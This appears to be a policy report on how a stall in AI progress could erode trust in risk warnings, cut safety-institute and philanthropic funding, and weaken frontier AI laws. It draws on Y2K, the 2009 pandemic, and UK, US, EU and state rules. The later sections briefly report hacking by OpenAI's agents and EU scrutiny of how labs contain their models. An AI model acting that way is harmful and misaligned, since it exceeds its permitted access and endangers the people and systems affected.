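Newspapers called the programme a fiasco, and the incoming health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer in early 1977, but the CDC kept its role. The government had evidently not given up on vaccination, since Califano launched a national drive to vaccinate children that year, which went well. When a different H1N1 flu arrived from Asia in the winter of 1977–78, the government did not try another mass campaign, and the outbreak was fairly mild.

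Neustadt and Fineberg thought Ford's advisers should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. American officials got the chance to do this 33 years later, in 2009. They ordered vaccine in the spring and decided later how to use it. This is a rare example of a government handling a warning better because an earlier one had failed.

### The year-2000 computer problem

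Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. Predictions ranged from incorrect bills to failures of power grids and air traffic control. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and the US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion.

The Y2K bug caused few failures, though some were serious. The Pentagon could not process information from some spy satellites, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had done much less to prepare and had little more trouble. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on old custom-built software and had benefited from repairs that others had paid for. Both points have some merit. Programmers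 undoubtedly fixed real faults, but that doesn't prove that the last $100 billion was well spent.

Critics blamed consultants and software companies for exaggerating the danger of the Y2K bug to make money. They also mocked Peter de Jager, the consultant who had done most to publicise it, even though he had said in 1999 that the world had avoided the worst. Officials' reputations suffered less. A US Senate committee called its final report "Crisis Averted", and John Koskinen, who had led the White House effort, later ran the Internal Revenue Service.

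Angry politicians had little to cut because Koskinen's council was a temporary body that closed within months, as planned. An AI safety institute is meant to be permanent, so it would still have a budget for critics to attack after a stall.

The year 2038 problem, a computer date fault similar to Y2K, has caused almost no public argument. Many older systems will run out of room to count seconds in January 2038, and engineers have been fixing them for years. They can demonstrate the fault on any affected machine by changing its clock, but nobody can yet run a comparable test for a superintelligent AI.

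### The 2009 flu pandemic

A new H1N1 virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency that month and a pandemic in June. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, said a pandemic threatened all of humanity. British officials planned for as many as 65,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case.

The 2009 swine flu pandemic was real, but for most people it was no worse than ordinary flu. Fewer than 500 people died in the UK. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, though researchers later estimated that between 150,000 and 575,000 people had died. The US Congress provided more than $7 billion for the response, and Britain spent about £1.2 billion. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used only around six million.

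This time, critics accused WHO of bad faith. Shortly before declaring the pandemic, WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website. It had also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret. In June 2010, the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts behind WHO's earlier pandemic guidance. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe condemned the waste of public money and what it called unjustified scares.

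In 2011, WHO's own review committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had helped write the review of the 1976 affair, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions. It criticised WHO for its secrecy and confusing definitions, and warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. A British review found the government's response proportionate. Neither review's findings got as much attention as the accusations.

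The damage to public trust was uneven. In France, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. This rise was far larger than a tornado study would predict, but it followed an expensive and badly organised campaign as well as a milder disease than expected.

WHO also lost money. It dismissed hundreds of headquarters staff in 2011, and its budget for outbreaks and crises fell from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15. The main reasons were the financial crisis, a strong Swiss franc and donors who preferred to fund other work. The controversy probably also made the outbreak budget harder to defend, but this is an inference.

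### Did the criticism delay the response to Ebola?

Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014. In June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said it was out of control. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

Many commentators have suggested that the attacks on WHO over its response to swine flu in 2009 made it too timid about Ebola in 2014. This is plausible, since Margaret Chan was still in charge, but it is not well documented. In internal emails and memos obtained by the Associated Press, officials discussing an emergency declaration in June 2014 objected that it might anger the African governments involved, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the delay in declaring an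 emergency was unjustifiable, and blamed a slow, reactive culture and a hope that diplomacy would be enough.

WHO declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014, while Ebola was already spreading. If fear of raising a false alarm had been holding it back, it would presumably have hesitated over polio too. The criticism may have contributed to the delay in declaring an Ebola emergency, but nobody has shown that it was a main cause. A scenario in which AI progress stalls can include a safety institute that goes quiet because of past ridicule, but the Ebola case doesn't prove that this happens.

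The effects of the delay are better documented. In 2016, WHO set up a new emergencies programme in response to criticism of its slowness, and it declared an emergency over Zika virus within months of the outbreak drawing international attention. A missed alarm seems to have changed WHO more than a supposed false one had. Volcano warnings may show a similar pattern. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* contrasts a 1976 evacuation in the Caribbean with the failures to warn at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019. Observers later judged the evacuation justified even though the feared eruption did not follow, while the failures to warn drew lasting criticism.

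### What carries over to AI

The 2009 pandemic is probably the closest of these cases to an AI stall. Technical experts warned of something few others could assess, critics suspected them of serving companies, and people disagreed about what counted as a pandemic. The accusation about motive did the most harm. Risk advocates who work for AI companies or take money from them could face the same accusation, as could those who keep changing what they mean by "AGI".

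Openness helps in most of these settings. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism and increase trust. An advocate who explains early in a stall why the forecast failed would probably do better than one who waits for critics to explain it. Some evidence suggests that silence can also mislead. Kotani and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment in which frequent evacuation advice raised evacuation rates at first, but later led people to treat the absence of advice as a reason to stay put. If an institute warns often and then stops, people may take its silence to mean that the danger has passed.

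The numbers from tornado research apply much less well to AI. A tornado warning is usually proved right or wrong within an hour, and people in some counties get several a year. Forecasters warn of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, so the public regularly sees correct warnings. AI risk advocates have no catastrophe to point to, and a stall would give them years without one. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) uses a simulation to suggest that the cry-wolf effect matters most where flood defences are strong and floods are rare. This is a reason to fear a larger effect for AI than for tornadoes.

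Research on longer-range warnings is scarce. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) covers forecasts for a season, which is much shorter than a five-year stall. Over five years, people may forget a warning, which would help the advocates, but they may instead remember only its most extreme version.

Weather warnings also come mostly from a single official source that few people regard as partisan. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of the actual rate. People who already distrust AI risk advocates would therefore probably count more false alarms after the same stall than people who trust them, a difference that averages from weather research would not show.

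False alarms about AI also burden different people than false earthquake alerts do. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* argues that earthquake alerts are useful only to people for whom a missed alert is worse than a false one, so every user must tolerate some false alarms. Someone who takes cover under a table during a false alarm loses a minute and has little reason to complain. Rules for frontier AI put most of their costs on a few rich companies, which would have a motive to remind legislators of a failed warning and the money to keep doing it for years.

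## How a stall would reach the funding of safety institutes and research

A stall could shrink safety budgets in two ways. Legislators or donors could stop believing the warnings and decide to spend less. Companies that wanted to use a failed warning against an AI safety institute would probably target its budget first, since cutting funding is easier than repealing a law. AI shares could also fall, leaving donors with less to give, whatever they believe. GO-Science does not say which of these led to the research cutbacks in "Slow Burn".

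### How each route works

Lost credibility would lead to a funding cut at a government institute in at least four steps. A prominent forecast fails, and someone points this out to the officials who control the institute's budget. The officials conclude that the institute is no longer needed, even though it may never have made a forecast. Finally, one of them proposes a cut while the budget is still being decided and prevails over the institute's defenders. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, a stall would lead to a cut this way only about a quarter of the time.

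A stall would affect private funding more directly than public funding, because a foundation may depend on one or two people, who can change their minds without a hearing or a vote. But foundations usually honour grants they have promised, so the organisations they support might not lose money for a year or more.

A stall could reduce funding through financial markets even if donors were still worried about AI. Investors would lower their expectations, AI shares would fall, donors would become poorer and foundations would stop renewing grants. Safety organisations suddenly lost funding from a major donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had promised about $160 million to various causes, including AI safety. The fund's staff resigned, though not because they had stopped worrying about AI. The fund closed, and some organisations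 never received money they had planned to spend.

A market crash can also reduce public funding, because it lowers tax revenue and a finance minister looking for savings may cut an AI institute along with other programs. The financial crisis helped shrink the World Health Organization's outbreak budget in a similar way.

### What the institutes have now

The UK AI Security Institute has much more money than its American counterpart, and its budget is settled for longer. The last row of the table again uses the example of a stall from January 2027 to the end of 2031.

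| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £60 million, plus part of a new £120 million | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very small, with no permanent director |
| Legal basis | Part of a government department | Part of a standards agency; a bill would put it into law |
| Next budget decisions | Spending review due in 2027; current plans end in March 2030 | Every year |
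| Main national election during the stall | By August 2029 | November 2028 |

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which it said would "maintain current operations". This was a 9% cut before inflation, made while AI was progressing quickly. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute but didn't specify the period. If the government spread this evenly over the three years to March 2030, the institute's yearly budget would rise to £100 million.

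DSIT calls its budget figures a guide and says it may move money away from work that is "not delivering the outcomes expected". After three years without a dangerous new model, a critic could argue that the institute fits that description. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute as a directorate of DSIT, so ministers could reorganise it without passing a law.

The US centre is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at about an eighth of the UK institute's. If the British increase comes to £40 million a year, the fraction will be closer to a thirteenth.

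Congress decides NIST's regular funding every year, according to the House Science Committee (2026), so a five-year stall would give opponents about five chances to cut it. The fiscal 2026 agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million of it to the centre. Because the $10 million is a maximum, an administration that had lost interest could presumably spend less on the centre and more on other AI work without a vote in Congress.

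However, closing the centre would save very little. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding, and the centre's share was about half of one per cent. A legislator might still want to close it as a symbolic gesture.

### What has happened without a stall

Both institutes have already changed their names and remits, and the US centre has been through a lot of turmoil. None of this was related to a slowdown in AI progress, but a scenario writer could easily attribute similar events to a stall.

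The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and AI-assisted weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The Labour government wanted to be seen as friendly to AI and economic growth, and many observers thought it also wanted to please the new US administration. Days before the name change, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety.

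The American change followed the 2024 election more directly. The institute survived President Trump's repeal of the 2023 executive order on AI, but in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "Safety" from its name and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its new remit emphasised voluntary agreements with companies, security tests and assessments of foreign AI. The latest name probably comes from Trump's decision in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence", which *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes as an attempt at rebranding.

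NIST also lost staff in 2025, because the administration was shrinking the whole federal workforce. Early reports said NIST would dismiss about 500 recent recruits. It dismissed about 70 at first, though hundreds of other employees later left, many through voluntary schemes. The administration also asked Congress to cut NIST's fiscal 2026 budget by $325 million. MeriTalk reports that the administration justified the cut by saying NIST had funded teaching materials that promoted "a radical climate agenda". A House panel rejected the cut, and Congress eventually gave NIST's main research account $492 million more than Trump had requested.

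The centre's troubles in 2026 were mostly about who controlled it. According to ABC News, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would start answering to the White House, and a White House official blamed coordination problems. Critics feared that politicians would soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

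Funding for AI testing has had surprisingly broad support. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. But Kratsios also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The centre could therefore lose money in a general cut even though the people making the cut supported the centre.

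Budget proposals for fiscal 2027 show how hard it can be to tell whether a stall caused a funding cut. House Appropriations Committee Democrats report a $119 million cut to NIST's research account, to $725 million. The Senate's bill gives the whole agency $1.1 billion, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* has no separate figure for the centre. If a stall began in January 2027, somebody would probably cite a cut like this as its first effect, even though legislators had drafted the cut while AI was still progressing rapidly.

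Elections can also push budgets up. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026) reports that Democrats expected to lead the House Science Committee after the November 2026 election and planned to resist cuts to research. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links Britain's extra £120 million to concern about security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These incidents seem to have done more to raise the institute's budget than any forecast, which suggests that a stall could weaken support for funding if it led to fewer of them.

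A scenario writer can separate the effect of lost credibility from other causes of a budget cut by estimating what the budget would have been without a stall. If a new British government took office in 2029 and cut its safety institute by 25% and all other research programmes by 10%, lost credibility could explain at most 15 percentage points of the institute's cut.

### How far private funders depend on AI shares

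The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their fortune came mainly from shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. Their exposure to AI depends largely on how one counts Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising but spends heavily on AI. In a crash, investors might sell Meta's shares because of that spending, or they might welcome the chance for Meta to cut it.

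Meta's shares lost about 64% of their value in 2022, though not because of AI. That year, Open Philanthropy cut its planned grants to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million, citing the fall in the stock market. This 30% cut was less than half as large as the fall in Meta's share price, presumably because the donors owned assets besides Meta stock and could choose which causes to protect. The cut affected global health rather than AI safety, but it shows that a foundation can reduce its grants when its donors lose money, even if their beliefs haven't changed.

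Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has also held a lot of cryptocurrency. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he largely finances, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, mostly for work on AI. The Future of Life Institute depends less directly on AI companies, because most of its endowment came from a gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. That may not do much to protect it from a stall, since cryptocurrency and technology shares have often fallen together.

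Some of the newest funding depends almost entirely on the value of AI shares. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Not all of this will go to AI safety, but many of these donors care about it. The OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. A stall could leave both groups unable to pay much of what they promised.

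Owning AI shares can make sense for a donor who worries about AI, because if AI progresses quickly, the money available to reduce the danger grows along with the danger. Philanthropists call this "mission hedging". In a stall, share prices would fall and the donor would have less money at a time when it is less urgently needed. But if progress resumed, the danger could return faster than a foundation could hire staff and find good projects, even if share prices recovered immediately.

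### A worked budget

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has a yearly budget of 100, with 40 from governments and 60 from private donors. The donors hold half their wealth in AI shares and give the same proportion of their wealth every year.

In a hypothetical example, the field has a budget of 100, with 60 from donors and 40 from governments. A stall causes AI shares to fall by 60%. The donors lose 30% of their wealth and reduce their giving in proportion, from 60 to 42. Governments then lose faith in the warnings and cut their contribution by a quarter, from 40 to 30, which leaves a budget of 72. Falling share prices account for 18 of the 28 lost, or almost two-thirds, and lost credibility accounts for the other 10. A commentator who saw only the total might blame lost credibility for all of it.

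The result depends heavily on what the donors own.

| Donors' wealth in AI shares | Budget after the market fall | After the public cut as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 | 86 |
| 50% | 82 | 72 |
| 95% | 66 | 56 |

The first row would apply if the field relied on donors with diversified wealth, and the last row if it relied on the founders and staff of AI companies. Private funders may increasingly be in the second group as the new pledges turn into grants.

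Donors might also lose confidence. If those in the middle row cut the share of their wealth they give by a quarter, their giving would fall from 42 to 31.5, and the field would have about 62 left.

Foundations can make cuts more gradual by basing each year's giving on their average wealth over three years. The budget in the middle row would then fall to 94 in the first year, 88 in the second and 82 in the third, before any cut in public funding. This would give organisations time to adjust, but it could mislead a scenario writer, because the worst year for grants would come two years after the crash, when most people had stopped talking about it.

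The size of the loss also depends on the date it is measured from. If AI shares triple and then fall by 60%, they are worth 20% more than before the rise. A field that had kept its budget steady during the boom might not need to cut anything, but one that had hired as fast as donations came in would be in serious trouble.

The same money might also buy more, because safety organisations compete with AI companies for researchers and computing power, and both would probably become cheaper in a crash. If the field's average costs fell by 10%, a budget of 72 would buy what 80 had bought before.

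Organisations would lose more or less than the average, depending on who funds them. The UK institute receives no money from Moskovitz's shares, so a fall in Meta would hardly affect it directly. A campaign group funded entirely by the donors in the example would lose 30% of its income even if every government kept its promises. Some public projects also depend on donations from companies. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, is due to receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. After a crash, companies might be more likely to keep giving credits than cash, because they can provide credits cheaply when they have idle computers.

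### What would protect an institute

Security work is probably the institutes' best protection against budget cuts. The UK institute tests whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and criminals would go on using existing models during a stall. The Treasury announced the extra £120 million alongside money for cyber defence and biosecurity, so ministers already treat the institute as part of national security. But the institute might keep its budget by abandoning other work. If it moved everyone who studied loss of control to ordinary cybercrime, it might survive a five-year stall and still be unable to recognise when AI progress had resumed.

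An institute also gains allies by doing work that other departments need. The Home Office would have reason to object to a cut that ended the research on criminal misuse. In the United States, the centre has assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, and those assessments are useful to officials who worry about competition with China, whether or not they believe in catastrophic risk. But a department facing cuts of its own may not defend the institute.

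Putting the US centre into law would give its funding only limited protection, because authorising money permits Congress to provide it but legislators would still have to appropriate it every year. In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to do this. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, a period that covers the entire example stall. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

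A statute would prevent a minister or commerce secretary from abolishing a safety institute on a whim, but it wouldn't guarantee the institute's funding. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 election, they stopped funding the office, and it closed in 1995, though Congress never repealed the law.

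### When a cut would be right

Some cuts would be justified if the risk had really fallen. In the earlier example, an onlooker who treats a long stall as evidence lowers their estimate of the chance of a future catastrophe from 50% to 25%. That person would have little reason to insist that spending stay the same, since other dangers need money too. An agency that asks for the same budget whatever happens also gives people a good reason to distrust it.

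The right budget depends on what the next pound would achieve, so halving the risk would not by itself justify halving the budget. A stall could make some research more valuable by giving it time to finish. Testing new models is a better candidate for cuts, because an institute should need fewer people for it if companies release a third as many important models. The case for cuts is weaker for research on controlling more capable systems, and for the small team that would watch for progress to restart.

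Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping such a team costs £20 million a year, or £100 million over a five-year stall, and that there is a 25% chance of a restart. The 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. The team would break even if, after a restart, it had about a one-in-five chance of preventing one attack of that size. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that its chances would be that good. This calculation leaves out any larger catastrophe, which is the main reason risk advocates would want to keep the team, but also the part of their case that would be hardest to persuade people of after a stall.

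## How frontier rules could be rolled back

Governments can weaken a law without repealing it by postponing it, overriding it with a higher law or not enforcing it. A law can also become irrelevant because the technology has changed. Since 2024, politicians have vetoed, revoked, delayed and tried to override AI rules while AI was progressing quickly. Rollbacks can therefore happen without a stall, and a scenario writer has to work out what a stall would add.

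### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the broadest frontier rules and applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the Act covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day the example stall begins.

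| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Basic duties from 10<sup>23</sup> operations, stricter ones from 10<sup>25</sup> | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Revenue at which the fullest duties begin | No minimum | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
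| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law also takes effect in 2027.

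Enforcement is currently getting stricter. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 1 September, it sent information requests to more than 30 companies, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports. Ten days later, when a journalist asked about the hacking by OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

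By October, the EU's AI Office was looking into how OpenAI and Anthropic test and contain their models, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as the first test of the new powers. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

### How fast each route works

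| Route | Who has to act | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking an executive order | The president | A day |
| Not enforcing a law | A regulator or attorney general | Immediate, and often unnoticed |
| Delaying a law | The legislature that passed it | Months |
| Repealing or rewriting a law | The legislature, usually with a governor or president | Months to years |
| Overriding state laws | Congress and the president | No success since the first attempt in May 2025 |
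| Outdated thresholds | Nobody | Probably one to several years |

Revoking an executive order is the fastest way to roll back a rule, but none of the three laws is an executive order. To repeal SB 53, opponents would need the support of both houses of California's legislature and the governor. In the EU, only the Commission could propose a repeal, and the European Parliament and most member states' governments would have to agree.

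A state can weaken its own AI law without a court order, as Colorado did. It passed a law against AI discrimination in 2024, delayed it once, and replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued, but no court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new version mainly requires companies to disclose that they are using AI, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The Colorado law wasn't a frontier rule, but the same combination of lawsuits and pressure from Washington could persuade a state to weaken one.

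Non-enforcement is the easiest route to imagine in a stall because the regulators are already small. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). New York's oversight office announced its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), but the attorney general has since created a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A government could move these staff to other work without a public vote.

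If New York officials stopped reading the incident reports, few outsiders would be able to tell. Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) points out that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers could not read them instead.

California's law lets developers write their own safety standards and relies on the attorney general to enforce them. In early 2026, the campaign group PauseAI accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model that fell short of the company's published standards, and demanded an investigation. PauseAI's director, Holly Elmore, told Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* that she thought OpenAI was "just testing the law". An attorney general would have even less reason to pursue such a complaint three years into a stall, when the model was old and had caused no catastrophe.

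### What the computing-power thresholds measure

The EU, California and New York all decide which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them, measured in operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications). A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text in the training data). A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is enough to trigger the EU's stricter duties but less than a quarter of the threshold in the American laws. A developer could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations by running 30,000 chips for about three months, if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

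Training compute is an attractive measure because developers can calculate it before training starts, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of the state bills use the same number. As long as scaling works, more computing power usually means a more capable model, so the threshold is a reasonable guide to which models deserve attention.

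It is less clear which models are above the threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. The list is probably incomplete, because developers rarely publish these figures. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says that Anthropic will have to register in New York too, but neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company.

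A stall would make the thresholds less useful. If bigger models were no better, companies would focus on making equally good models with less computation. Suppose the best models at the start of the stall took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The table shows how many operations a developer would need to match them later, at two rates of efficiency improvement. The Centre for Future Generations cites the faster rate, a threefold gain each year. The slower rate is arbitrary.

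| Years into the stall | If efficiency triples every year | If efficiency doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 | 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

At the faster rate, it would take about a year before a new model could match the old frontier without triggering the American laws, and just over three years before one could avoid the EU's stricter duties. At the slower rate, the American thresholds would keep covering such models for a little over three years, and the EU's would cover them for the whole stall. The laws would still cover the older, larger models, but developers might stop offering those once they had cheaper replacements.

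Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that SB 53 would not have covered the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests found them much easier to hijack than similar American ones. The law counts the computing power used for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so developers can't escape it by shifting computing power from the first to the second. But it does not count the computation a model uses while answering, which can make a small model perform like a larger one.

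If progress resumed because of a new architecture that relied less on scaling, as GO-Science suggests it might, the thresholds could fail completely. The first dangerous model could need far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a start-up with hardly any revenue might build it. That start-up would have no obligations under the California and New York laws.

The EU is better prepared for this, because its AI Office can apply the stricter duties to a model below 10<sup>25</sup> operations if it decides that the model poses a systemic risk. Starting in 2027, a California state department must report each year on whether the thresholds need updating, but only legislators can change them. Companies would probably ask them to raise the thresholds rather than lower them. CSIS suggests that if models at 10<sup>26</sup> operations went for months without a serious incident, the threshold might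 rise to 10<sup>27</sup>. Five years without one would be a much stronger argument for raising it.

### California's veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 by a large majority in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so regulating only the biggest could give the public a false sense of security. He also said the bill lacked an empirical basis and applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic uses. Michigan Public (2024) adds that the rules could have burdened the state's AI companies in a global race.

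Newsom wrote that AI capabilities were continuing to scale "at an impressive pace", and agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In the wider debate, some opponents said that advocates had worried about much smaller models that proved harmless. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that developers would have to certify a model's abilities before training it, although even experts on frontier models admitted that these were hard to predict.

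Fast progress then helped revive the idea. Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which said that capabilities had "rapidly improved" since the veto (*California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*). SB 53 followed the report's recommendations and was much narrower than SB 1047. The state Senate approved it 37 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Newsom signed it a year after the veto. If AI progress stalled, supporters of a defeated bill might wait much longer for a second chance.

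### The revoked order and the fight over state laws

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, arguing that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Revoking it did not require a vote in Congress or a stall in AI progress.

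Republicans in Congress then tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House approved a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate took it out (Sinha, 2025, *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble*). The House had passed the bill 215 to 214, and the Senate removed the moratorium 99 to 1. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, SB 53 became a top target in Washington immediately after Newsom signed it. In November, Republican lawmakers circulated new language to override state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

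When Congress again did not act, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state law.

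Supporters of these measures mostly argued that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies and help China overtake the United States. They also made the partisan complaint that some states were forcing ideology into AI. In August 2025, amid talk of a slowdown, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote online that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong because no company had raced ahead with self-improving AI. After only a few disappointing months, the administration could already argue that the warnings had failed, though this wasn't the main case for overriding state laws.

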